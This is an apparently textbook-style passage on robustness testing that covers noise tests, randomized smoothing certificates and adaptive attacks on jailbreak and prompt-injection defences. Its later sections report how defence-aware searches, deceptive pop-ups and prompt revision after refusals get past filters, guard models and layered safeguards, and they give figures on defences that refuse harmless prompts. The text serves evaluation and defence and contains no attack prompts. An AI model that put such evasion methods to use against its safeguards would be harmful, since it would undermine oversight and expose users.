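Passing a noise test doesn't show that a network can handle other kinds of corruption either. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Ford and colleagues did better in noise than an ordinary one, but under the most severe change of contrast it got only 55% of images right, compared with 85% for the ordinary network. In *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random p-norm Corruptions*, Siedel, Shao and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images with random noise of up to 0.04 per pixel value. Its average error over 19 kinds of corruption fell from 51.3% to 47.7%, but with the four kinds of noise excluded, it rose from 46.2% to 47.0%.

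To get a guarantee against attack out of noise, the developer has to change how the model answers, as in randomized smoothing.

### Whether attacks estimate the risk from noise

Safety engineers sometimes use attacks as a cautious estimate of how a system will cope with random disturbances. Rossolini (2026), in *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?*, tested whether this works. Except when the changes were large, attacks fooled a ResNet-50 network on far more images than random changes of the same size did, even with 700,000 random changes per image.

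Rossolini then measured how special the attack directions are by drawing noise that leans towards them. Each draw is κv plus ordinary bell-curve noise, rescaled to the size of the attack, where v is a unit vector in the direction of the attack. At κ = 0 the noise is purely random, and at very large κ it reproduces the attack. The reference value is κ = d^(1/4), or about 20 for an ImageNet image. At that value, the noise has about 5% of its length along v, while purely random noise typically has about 0.26%.

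The table shows results for ResNet-50 on 2,000 ImageNet images, with changes of at most 8/255 to each pixel value. PGD takes many small steps along the gradient, while FGSM takes only one. DN is Rossolini's own attack, which searches for directions whose neighbours also cause errors.

| Attack | Success rate | Error rate when noise leans towards the attack |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 100% | 3.1% |
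| FGSM | 90.9% | 14.4% |
| DN | 99.5% | 17.8% |

The attack that succeeds most often is the worst guide to the risk from noise, because it finds very narrow weaknesses. Even the right-hand column probably overstates that risk, since its noise leans towards the attack about 20 times as much as random noise would. When the lean was very slight, at κ = 2, the images with the highest error rates were largely the same as under purely random noise. By κ = 10, the match was much weaker.

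The model's confidence was a better guide to the risk from noise. At κ = 5, most of the images with high error rates were ones the model had classified with low confidence. Attacks also cause errors on images the model classifies confidently, so a system that sends uncertain cases to a person might catch many errors from noise but miss an attack.

### When there is no attacker

For a system that faces only accidents, average error under random noise can be a better measure than adversarial risk. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (Wang, Webb and Rainforth, 2019) gives the example of a network that diagnoses disease from medical scans, where the imaging equipment adds random noise. Suppose one network classifies 80% of scans correctly under every small change, but is wrong on half of the noisy copies of the rest. It misdiagnoses 10% of patients. Another network is right on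 95% of noisy scans, so it misdiagnoses 5% of patients, even if an attacker could fool it on almost every scan. The first network would have the lower adversarial risk, although it misdiagnoses twice as many patients.

Wang, Webb and Rainforth measure what they call statistical robustness by the average error rate on randomly corrupted inputs. One corrupted copy of each input is often enough to estimate it, because the errors in the estimates for each input average out over a large dataset. Training a model for it takes no more computation than ordinary training, since the developer only has to add noise to the inputs.

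Results from tests with random noise also carry over better to new data than results from tests under attack. Wang, Webb and Rainforth cite an earlier experiment on CIFAR-10 in which adversarial training gave 97% accuracy under attack on the training images but only 47% on new ones. Adversarial training also tends to lower accuracy on clean images, and *Probabilistically Robust Learning* looks for a compromise between average and worst-case performance. One option is to require that, for each input, at most a small share ρ of the permitted changes cause an error. An overall average can hide patients whose scans are unusually sensitive to noise, and a limit for each input protects them. But even with ρ set at 0.1%, many harmful changes can remain, and any one of them is enough for an attacker.

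Average-case tests can find faults that matter even when there is no attacker. Siedel and colleagues added barely visible random noise to images from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The noise raised an ordinary network's error rate from 23.2% to about 26%. Training on most kinds of noise removed this increase but raised the error rate on clean images.

An average over random noise is enough only when nobody has a reason to choose the corruption. A hospital using the network to read its own scans may need only the average, but an insurer using it to check scans that claimants send in needs the worst case, because a claimant can gain from altering a scan.

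## Turning noise into a guarantee against attack

An insurer checking claimants' scans can use noise to build a system whose answers provably survive small deliberate changes, even though it can't rely on a noise test. Randomized smoothing does this by classifying many noisy copies of an input and returning the most common answer. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) worked out how large a change this vote can withstand. Their guarantee is stronger than earlier ones, and nobody can improve on it without knowing more about the model than how often it gives each answer on noisy copies.

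### From votes to a certified radius

The original model is the base classifier, and the system that takes the vote is the smoothed classifier. Cohen and colleagues certify an answer in four steps:

1. Make 100 copies of the input, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, and find the base classifier's most common answer.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many get that answer.
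3. Use the count to calculate a lower bound p on the true share of noisy copies that get the answer. The bound has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high.
4. If p is above one half, return the answer with a certified radius of R = σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

The radius limits the length of the attacker's change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. The second step needs new copies because an answer that won the first vote by luck would look more common than it is if the same copies were reused.

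Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the true share may be slightly below 1. If it were 0.99993, the chance of all 100,000 agreeing would be 0.99993¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.1%. We therefore take p to be 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.81σ.

| Copies that agree, out of 100,000 | Lower bound p | Certified radius | Radius when σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 3.81σ | 1.91 |
| 99,000 | 0.989 | 2.29σ | 1.15 |
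| 60,000 | 0.595 | 0.24σ | 0.12 |

Larger samples raise the maximum radius very slowly. The maximum is 3.2σ with 10,000 copies. A radius of 4σ takes about 220,000 copies, all given the same label, and 5σ takes about 24 million. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image with 100,000 copies, so at that speed 24 million would take more than seven hours.

### Why a flat boundary is the worst case

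Suppose the base classifier labels a share p of the noisy copies of an image x as "cat", and an attacker adds a change δ to the image. The noisy copies of the attacked image follow the same bell curve, but centred on x + δ. The certificate has to hold for every possible base classifier, so the proof is based on the one that loses the most "cat" votes when the curve shifts.

That classifier would answer "cat" at the points that the shift makes rarer by the largest factor. This factor depends only on how far a point lies along δ. The worst classifier therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with "cat" on the near side and another answer beyond it.

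For a share p of the noise to fall on the near side, the boundary must be σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. After the attack, the share of "cat" votes is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ),

where ‖δ‖ is the length of the change. This is above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). With p = 0.99 and σ = 0.5, a change of length 0.5 leaves at least 91% of the votes for "cat", and a change of length 1 leaves at least 63%. The vote can't tie until the length reaches 1.16.

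The same formula appeared earlier as an estimate of the distance from an image to the nearest error, but that estimate was reliable only if the boundary was nearly flat. For the smoothed classifier, a flat boundary is the worst case, so any other shape gives at least as much protection. The theorem holds for any base classifier, however it was designed or trained.

The smoothed classifier's prediction can also hold well beyond the certified radius. If the base classifier's errors fill a narrow strip centred on the image x, and 49% of the noisy copies land in it, the certified radius is only 0.025σ. But because the strip is centred on x, moving the image in any direction can't increase that share, so the errors never reach a majority. In a test on ImageNet with σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues attacked images that the smoothed classifier had classified correctly and certified. They found a successful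 attack within 1.5 times the certified radius for 17% of the images, and within twice the radius for 53%.

### How this differs from a noise test

In an ordinary noise test, the developer adds noise only during testing, and the deployed model classifies each input once without it. With smoothing, the deployed system classifies many noisy copies of each input and takes a vote, and the certificate covers only that system. An attacker could still fool the base classifier by finding a region of errors too small to noticeably affect the vote. A developer who certifies the smoothed classifier but deploys the base classifier to save time therefore has no guarantee.

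A noise test usually gives a pass rate over many images, while a certificate depends on the margin of the vote on one image. Suppose a base classifier is right on 90% of all noisy copies. If its errors are all the copies of 10% of the images, the smoothed classifier can certify correct answers for the other 90% of images, with radii of up to 3.81σ. If it is instead right on 90% of the copies of each image, the smoothed classifier can certify every image, but only to a radius of about 1.28σ.

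As with poisoned training data, the certificate is useful even when the attacker has already altered the image. If the change was smaller than the certified radius, the model would have given the original image the same answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

Making a prediction takes far fewer noisy copies of an image than certifying that prediction does. With 100 copies per image, Cohen and colleagues made each ImageNet prediction in 0.15 seconds. Their system classified 65% of images correctly and abstained on 12%, where no class was clearly ahead.

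An attacker may be able to use this to block an answer that they can't change. In the example with p = 0.99 and σ = 0.5, a change of length 1.1 is within the certified radius but may leave "cat" with only 55% of the votes. A system that takes 100 votes would then abstain about 99% of the time, while one that takes 10,000 would almost always answer.

The system must also draw fresh noise for each input, because the probabilities depend on the noise being independent of the input. If an attacker knows in advance which 100 noise patterns the system will use, they can look for a change that works against those particular patterns.

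### The cost in accuracy

For a given vote share, a larger σ gives a larger radius. But more noise hides more of the image, so the base classifier makes more mistakes. The table shows Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results with a ResNet-50 network, which gets about 76% of images right without smoothing. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the system classifies correctly and certifies to the given radius.

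| Noise σ | Accuracy without attack | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 | Certified at 2.0 | Certified at 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 19% | 12% |

The zeros come from the limit of 3.81σ, which is 0.95 for σ = 0.25 and 1.91 for σ = 0.5.

A network trained only on clean images does badly on noisy ones, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs with noise. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, instead cleaned each noisy copy with a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise, and then passed it to an ordinary classifier. They retrained neither network. The theorem still applies because the two networks together count as the base classifier. Their method achieved a certified accuracy of 71% at a radius of 0.5, 14 percentage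 points better than any earlier method.

The diffusion model sometimes estimates the noise wrongly and returns an image that differs noticeably from the original. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) trained the classifier on the cases where these errors were most likely to cause a misclassification.

| Certified radius on ImageNet | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 |
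|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 64% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 40% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 29% |

The improvement since 2019 is large, but Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 ImageNet images. The 74% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, so it is not clearly better than the 71% from 2022.

The results in each column also come from more than one value of σ, while a deployed system normally has to use one. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses a second smoothed classifier to choose σ for each input. That choice needs its own certificate, since an attacker might otherwise change the answer by changing σ. The final certified radius is the smaller of the radius for the choice of σ and the radius for the classification.

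On ImageNet, their system certified 60.6% of images at a radius of 0.5, 48.0% at 1.0 and 17.0% at 2.0. A fixed σ of 0.5 certified slightly more at the first two radii, 64.4% and 52.4%, but none at 2.0. On CIFAR-10, their system took 60% longer than ordinary smoothing, about 23 seconds per image with 10,000 copies.

Other researchers have tried to reduce the computing time. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) compares its method with two that use diffusion models, which took about 8 and 12 times as long as plain smoothing. Its method is 9 to 12 times faster than those two but certifies fewer ImageNet images.

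*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a nearly tenfold speed-up from treating the network as linear near each input and calculating the effect of the noise. This approximation makes the method's certificates harder to trust, because the theorem of Cohen and colleagues requires a valid lower bound on the true vote share, which an approximation doesn't provide without a bound on its error.

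Certificates can also be produced without noise. *LipNeXt* (2026) derives them from a limit on how fast the network's output can change as its input changes. Networks of this kind used to do poorly on ImageNet, but with billion-parameter models, the new design beat earlier ones by 8% at a radius of 1.

### Small changes to every pixel

Attack tests often limit the change to each pixel value, while these certificates cover changes up to a certain overall length. If an attacker can change each of d values by up to η, the whole change can be as long as η√d. A certified radius R therefore covers every such attack only if η is below R/√d. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, √d is about 388, so a radius of 1 covers changes of up to about 0.0026 per value, roughly two thirds of the smallest step an ordinary image file can record.

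Attack tests commonly allow each value to change by up to eight of those steps, so the whole change can have a length of up to 12.2. Certifying against a change of that length with 100,000 copies would require a σ of at least 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white. The base classifier would also have to give the same answer on every copy, which it could hardly do while still recognising images.

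In *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) tested whether other kinds of noise work better. They found that uniform noise does when the budget limits the sum of the absolute changes to all the values. On ImageNet, uniform noise certified 55% of images at a budget of 0.5 and 25% at a budget of 4, compared with 48% and 14% for the best earlier method.

When the budget limits the change to each value, however, no kind of noise can do much better than Gaussian noise. Yang and colleagues prove that the certifiable change per value shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d for any certificate that uses only the vote share, even if the noise varies from input to input. A certificate that used more information about the base classifier could avoid this limit, but the one they describe takes 100 times as long to compute.

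The theorem assumes that the noise leaves some chance of telling apart any two inputs that differ by at least 1 in a single value, such as one black pixel turned white. Many tasks don't need this much detail. Cohen and colleagues show that when an image's width and height double, σ can also be doubled. The classifier can average each block of four pixels, which halves the noise, and then answer as it would on the smaller image. The certified radius doubles, and so does √d, so the certifiable change per value stays the same. The theorem allows this because the extra noise hides single-pixel differences, which breaks its assumption. High resolution therefore weakens the guarantee mainly when the task depends on fine detail.

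### Smoothing text

Smoothing also works for other kinds of data, including training sets, as in the work of Rose and Oprea. Text needs a different kind of noise, since a random number can't be added to a word. *CluCERT* (2025) makes randomly altered copies of a sentence by masking some words and replacing them with words of similar meaning, then returns the most common class. The certificate covers changes to a small number of words.

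In a simpler version, the system only hides words, and the certificate works like the one for models trained on random samples of the data. Suppose a message has 100 words, and the classifier sees ten randomly chosen words in each copy. If an attacker replaces three words, the chance that none of them is visible is

(90 × 89 × 88)/(100 × 99 × 98) = 72.7%.

The attack can therefore affect at most 27.3% of the copies, so an answer that had more than 77.3% of the votes before the attack keeps its majority.

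The answer needs 97.8% of the votes to be certified against six replaced words. Seven replaced words can affect more than half the copies, so no majority is large enough. If the classifier sees only five words per copy, certificates can cover up to twelve replaced words, but it will make more mistakes because it sees only a twentieth of the message. The number of hidden words thus plays the same role as σ for images.

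The calculation doesn't cover inserted words. *AdaptDel* (2025) uses random deletion, which is better suited to them. If the deletions remove every inserted word, the remaining text could also have come from the original message.

### Whether the certified distance matches the attack

A limit on the number of changed words is realistic if the attacker can alter only a few words of somebody else's document, but much less realistic if the attacker writes the whole message. A spammer can rewrite an advertisement from scratch. Someone who wants a chatbot to answer a forbidden question can rephrase it, translate it or add a long string of nonsense. Any of these can easily exceed a limit of six words.

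Some changes within the budget should change the answer. "The film was good" and "the film was bad" differ by one word, so a classifier that gets both right can't have a certificate for either sentence that covers every one-word change.

Voting is also harder to apply to chatbots because it needs repeated answers, and a language model given 100,000 altered copies of a prompt may write nearly as many different replies. The developer can sort the replies into a few classes, such as "complied" and "refused", but the certificate then covers only the class, not the content of the reply. Writing 100,000 replies one at a time, at one second each, would also take about 28 hours.

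Budgets can fail to match even for numerical data. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies smoothing to a language model used to detect network intrusions. The model's robustness under attack exceeded its certified accuracy in every test, by up to 30 percentage points, and the paper interprets this gap as a sign that the certificates are conservative.

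But the two figures measure different things. The attack could change each feature by up to 0.15, while the certificate covered changes with a total length of up to 0.15. Changing nine features by 0.15 each gives a length of 0.45, three times the certified radius. The robustness figure also left out inputs that the model had misclassified before the attack, while certified accuracy normally counts them as failures. If a model is right on 80% of inputs and every attack fails, its robustness by this measure is 100%, but its certified accuracy can't exceed 80%. The attacks were also designed against a different model, so they are weak evidence of how the smoothed detector would perform against an attack designed for it.

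## Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

Many systems have no certificate for the attacks that matter most, so the evidence has to come from tests. Random trials, such as noise tests, show little about how a system holds up against an attacker, who can try many times and learn from each failure. To test this, someone who knows the defence has to attack the system.

### Random trials and repeated attempts

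As with noisy copies of an image, about 3/p random trials without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p. For example, 3,000 trials without a failure give that confidence that the rate is below about 0.1% for inputs drawn the same way, because a system that failed 0.1% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of passing all 3,000 (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

If each of an attacker's tries succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. At p = 0.1%, an attacker succeeds 63% of the time with 1,000 tries and 95% of the time with 3,000. So 3,000 trials with no successful attack can't exclude a weakness that an attacker would very probably hit in 3,000 tries. Keeping an attacker with 1,000 tries below a 1% chance of success requires p to be below 0.001%, and establishing that takes about 300,000 trials with no successful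 attack.

A success rate therefore means little without the number of tries. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives the example of an attack that works on 1% of tries, which has about a 60% chance of working at least once in 90 tries. (A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to do something its developer forbids.) The rate also depends on how successes are counted. An evaluator can count a request as broken if any try succeeds, or only if all of them do. *The Great Pretender* (2026) considers the second rule, which measures how reliable an attack is. A prompt that works half the time has a 99.9% chance of at least one success in ten tries and a 0.1% chance of ten successes. If a single success does the damage, only the higher figure is relevant.

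The formula can overstate what repetition achieves, because real requests differ in difficulty. Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, gave an attacker ten attempts at each of 300 harmful requests. Their strongest defence adds safety instructions to every request and checks every reply. On the model Qwen2.5-7B, it let through 9.7% of a fixed set of prompts. If every request had a 9.7% chance of success on each try, ten tries would succeed on 64% of requests. The attacker succeeded on 45%, probably because some requests are much harder than others. With no defence, the success rate rose from 34% on the fixed prompts to 74% with ten attempts.

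Most of that rise came from repeated attempts. An attacker that never saw the model's replies still succeeded on 41 of 100 sampled requests against the same defence. On one of the two models tested, testing with the fixed prompts also ranked two defences in the wrong order.

An attacker who learns from failures can need far fewer tries. Hwang and Seok (2026), in *What Response Marginals Miss*, prove this for an inspector searching an image classifier for a backdoor trigger, and similar counting applies to an attacker searching for a weakness. If exactly one of 1,536 possible triggers works, a random guess succeeds 0.065% of the time. An inspector who learns only whether each guess worked may need 1,535 queries to find the trigger. If the classifier also returns the class it chose instead, ten queries can be enough, because each wrong guess can eliminate half of the remaining possibilities.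 Hwang and Seok also construct a case where every trigger has the same success rate as before but the search takes up to 511 queries. A developer therefore can't determine how long a search would take from the success rate of random guesses.

### Twelve defences attacked again

Researchers on adversarial examples met this problem years before language models became widespread. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) recounts that variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke defences for image classifiers, including many published at leading conferences. In 2017, for instance, Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. Some defences only hid the gradient, a fault that noise tests can expose. Training on a fixed set of attacked images did not help for long either. Generating new attacks against the model throughout training did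 give meaningful robustness, but only against the kind of attack used.

Nasr and colleagues argue that developers of language-model defences then forgot the lesson. Most tested their defences on old attack prompts, or on general-purpose attacks with small budgets. Nasr and colleagues retested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Some of these defences are meant to stop jailbreaks, and others prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email or a calendar entry.

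The table covers the seven add-on defences tested on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks for agents, with two models from 2025. The fixed attack is a standard template that comes with AgentDojo. The defence-aware attack is an automated search that could query the defended system up to 800 times per scenario.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, defence-aware | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, defence-aware |
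|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks off outside text) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON (hidden second run) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

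GPT-5 Mini withstood the fixed attack every time, even with no defence. By the same calculation as for the 3,000 random trials, no failures in 80 scenarios puts the failure rate below about 3.7% with 95% confidence. That bound is correct for the template and similar scenarios, but the search still succeeded in 75% of the 80. Successful searches also took few queries, with medians between 13 and 46 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and between 38 and 110 for GPT-5 Mini.

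The other five defences did no better. The search raised the attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, from a reported 2% on the fixed tests to 96%. The rate reached 98% against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers, which are both jailbreak defences. The attack on StruQ worked in every case tested, and a model protected by Data Sentinel was about as easy to redirect as an undefended one.

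Against MELON on the model Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time without information about the defence and 95% of the time with access to the paper and implementation.

Nasr and colleagues also ran a red-teaming competition, in which people try to break a system so that its developers learn where it fails. More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes. The competition and the automated search shared 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in each scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours the people, since many of them attacked each scenario and the search ran only once. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

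The participants didn't know whether a defence was present, and most of their submissions failed. Against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without the MELON defence and 0.4% succeeded with it. But at 0.4% per try, an attacker with 500 independent tries would still have about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

### Results from 2026

Later experiments found the same gap, though its size varies a lot. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the most successful fixed attack on each prompt-injection defence with the most successful defence-aware one. On a small Qwen model, the average success rate was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for defence-aware ones. On a small Llama model, the defence-aware average was 11.5 percentage points higher. These differences are hard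 to interpret because the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the defence-aware ones on 40 cases selected for being vulnerable.

Comparing defences on the same 40 cases avoids that problem. The average success rate of six defence-aware attacks on the Qwen model was 32.1% with no defence and 33.8% with PIGuard, so the filter gave no protection. PIGuard had seemed to cut the average success rate of the fixed attacks from 33.3% to 3.3%.

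The paper also presents a new defence, which trains the model to check each action against the user's request. The most successful of the six attacks worked in three of 40 cases (7.5%). That is a much better result than most, but with so few cases it is also compatible with a true rate of around 20%. All six attacks are general methods, and an attack designed for this particular defence might succeed more often.

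Web agents, which click and type on websites for a user, did worse. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) measured how often a deceptive pop-up led an agent to complete a harmful action, such as downloading a malicious file. The attacker knew how each defence worked and had ten rounds to adjust each page. The attack succeeded about 92% of the time on average across the defences, both for agents that see only screenshots and for agents that can also read the page's elements.

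Most of these defences had already failed against the fixed pages, so the 92% is not mainly a result of adaptation. Adaptation made more difference against defences that had seemed to work. For SnapGuard, which inspects screenshots, it raised the attack's success rate from 15.9% to 80.6% with one kind of agent and from 24.3% to 78.3% with the other.

Zhang and colleagues retrained a detector called WARD on the fixed pages, and the attack's success rate on those pages fell from about 90% to zero. But the detector's false alarm rate on harmless versions of the pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 38.9% for one kind of agent and 76.7% for the other. It had apparently learned to recognise the pop-ups rather than what made them dangerous.

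For jailbreaks, Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Defense*, tested Llama Guard 3, a model that screens for harmful content, as protection for DeepSeek V4 Flash. It cut the success rate of plain harmful requests from 25.9% to 2.8%. Against an attack that revised its prompts after each refusal, it cut the success rate only from 98% to 97.9%. The success rate of another attack of this kind fell from 50% to 39.9%. Success also depended heavily on the model being attacked. The attack that succeeded 98% of the time on undefended DeepSeek V4 Flash succeeded 19% of the time on undefended Kimi K3.

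The defence that Le and colleagues propose writes a new rule after each attack that a judge model marks as successful. With this defence, the two attacks on DeepSeek V4 Flash had success rates of 17.8% and 7.8%. Because the rules accumulate during the test, these rates depend partly on how many attacks came earlier, and a newly installed copy might do worse.

### Whether layers fail independently

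If every defence fails against some attacks, one response is to combine several. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes this approach, defence in depth, as having multiple protections so that safety is maintained even if some fail. How much it helps depends on whether the defences fail on the same inputs.

Suppose two layers each stop 90% of attacks. If their failures are independent, 10% of attacks pass the first layer and 10% of those pass the second, so 1% get through. If both layers miss exactly the same attacks, 10% get through and the second layer adds nothing. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula. For layers that miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the same inputs, the share that passes both is

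p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. With both shares at 10%, this is 0.01 + 0.09ρ.

| Correlation ρ | Attacks that pass both layers | Chance of at least one success in 20 independent tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 68% |
| 1 | 10% | 88% |

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often combined safeguards miss the same harmful actions when checking what an AI agent is about to do. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of the 560 actions they should have blocked. If their failures had been independent, both would have missed 1.1% of the actions, but both missed 5.2%, a correlation (ρ) of about 0.43. A list of fixed rules missed 13.4% on its own, but combining it with a judge reduced the misses to 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their failures were independent.

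A layer's own accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much it adds to the other layers. Yang found that an extra set of rules cut the rule layer's misses by a fifth but caught nothing that a panel of three judges had let through.

None of these actions came from an attacker adapting to the safeguards. Someone who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them, which leaves only the judge and its 10.5%. Even without an attacker, the rules missed 52.9% of the actions in a set from an unfamiliar domain. Yang measured near-independence on those particular actions, and it may not hold for the ones an attacker would choose.

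Alotaibi and Ahmed used defence-aware attacks on a stack of seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older open model that is easy to jailbreak. One of the seven, a guard model, provided nearly all the protection, so they also tested the other six without it. Attacks on each of those six separately succeeded on between 65% and 75% of requests. Multiplying the six rates would suggest that only 14% of requests could get past all six, but 47% had beaten every layer separately. An attack that targeted the six together succeeded on 57%, not far below the 65% for the best single layer.

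Much of the overlap between the safeguards' failures arises because some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others, whatever safeguards surround the model. Two runs of the same attack on the unprotected model agreed about as closely on which requests got answered as any two safeguards did, so the experiment doesn't show that particular pairs of safeguards share a weakness. But the failures were still far from independent, and the prediction from testing safeguards separately was too optimistic in every comparison precise enough to show a difference.

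Even the guard model's strength depended on the attack. It let through 3% under one kind of attack and 19% under another that had about a thirtieth of the search budget. A developer who ran only the first test would have underestimated the guard's failure rate against the second attack by a factor of about six.

Adding a layer can also weaken a defence if that layer controls whether the others run. Bayoumi and colleagues first built their defence with a classifier that let apparently safe requests skip the other layers. It let through 116 of the 300 harmful requests, and these accounted for 73% of all successful attacks, so they removed the classifier.

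### Objections to this kind of test

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with a great deal of computing power, which draws the complaint that nobody faces an attacker with unlimited resources. They make this assumption because they want to know whether a defence works, not how much computation it takes to break. They add that a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in a day doesn't offer security in the sense that cryptography does. Many of the attacks also needed little computing power. Bayoumi and colleagues ran both the attacker and the target on one consumer graphics card.

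The complaint has more force when the developer can enforce a limit on the number of tries, for example by closing accounts after a few failures. The threat model should then include that limit, and the test should apply it. But attackers can open new accounts or practise on a different agent. Zhang and colleagues tuned pages against one agent and then showed them to two others with the same defences. The average success rates were between 84% and 95%, without any practice queries on the new agents.

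A failed attack does not prove that a defence works, since the attacker may have been bad at it. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent, a defence that operates outside the language model. The defence-aware attack succeeded 2.6% of the time, less than the standard attack's 4.2%. An attacker who knows the defence can still use the standard attack, so a defence-aware test with a lower success rate has not found the worst case. The paper concludes that the low figure may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence.

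Failed attacks are still evidence of robustness, and the more likely they were to succeed if a weakness existed, the stronger the evidence. If experts who have the source code and have broken similar systems before try for a week and fail, that should reassure a developer much more than finding that the system withstands last year's prompts. Their failure is still weaker evidence than a certificate, which also covers attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

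A defence can be worth having even if a determined attacker gets past it. Nasr and colleagues accept this for filters, which stop unsophisticated attacks and are easy to install. Whether such a defence is enough depends on how much harm one successful attack does. A spam filter is useful even if it misses one message in 20, but a safeguard meant to stop a model from giving instructions for making a weapon is not much use if an attacker can get past it in 50 tries.

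Defences can also make a system less useful, and a system that refuses nearly everything can easily have an attack success rate near zero. With PIGuard, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 39% of its ordinary tasks, down from 74%. Progent roughly halved the agent's usefulness in two of the settings tested. Alotaibi and Ahmed's seven-layer stack refused 83% of harmless prompts, compared with 8% for the unprotected model.

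### How to run the test

1. Write down the threat model before testing. It should state what counts as a success, what the attacker can see and change, and how many tries they get. It may also say which attackers are out of scope. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) claims only that its detector finds new unsafe inputs from people who aren't adapting to it, and expressly makes no claim about attackers who know the detector.
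2. Give the testers the defence, including its design, code and thresholds. Otherwise a good result may only mean that they didn't guess how it works.
3. Attack the whole system as deployed. Tests of single layers are useful for finding layers that do nothing, but they don't add up to a result for the stack.
4. Use several kinds of attack, and include people. The guard model's 3% and 19% show how far one kind of attack can mislead, and the competition showed that people find weaknesses that an automated search misses.
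5. Run the same attacks with the defence switched off. If they fail there as well, the test has shown very little about the defence. The attack that broke 74% of requests on unprotected Vicuna broke only about 15% on the more cautious Llama 2, which left little for any safeguard to stop.
6. Have people check a sample of the results. Automated graders make mistakes, and an attack can exploit them. In a sample of 618 responses that included the hardest ones to judge, a person counted 494 successful attacks and the graders counted 402.
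7. Report the effort spent, the success rate by number of attempts, and the effect on ordinary use.
8. Keep the fixed sets for regression testing, which means rerunning old attacks after every update to check that old weaknesses have not returned. A failure there is a real failure. A pass shows only that those attacks no longer work.

For the seventh step, suppose four testers who have the source code spend 200 hours on 50 forbidden tasks, making up to 800 attempts at each.

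| Attempts allowed per task | Tasks broken, out of 50 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 4 | 8% |
| 100 | 15 | 30% |
| 800 | 22 | 44% |

A developer could truthfully advertise this system as having a 2% attack success rate. A customer who can reliably block people after ten failed attempts should plan for about 8%, and one who can't limit attempts should plan for at least 44%.

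## Checking whether training itself selects the errors

The attacks described so far came from someone who wanted the system to fail. Worst-case errors can also arise without an attacker, when a developer trains a model to do well on a flawed score.

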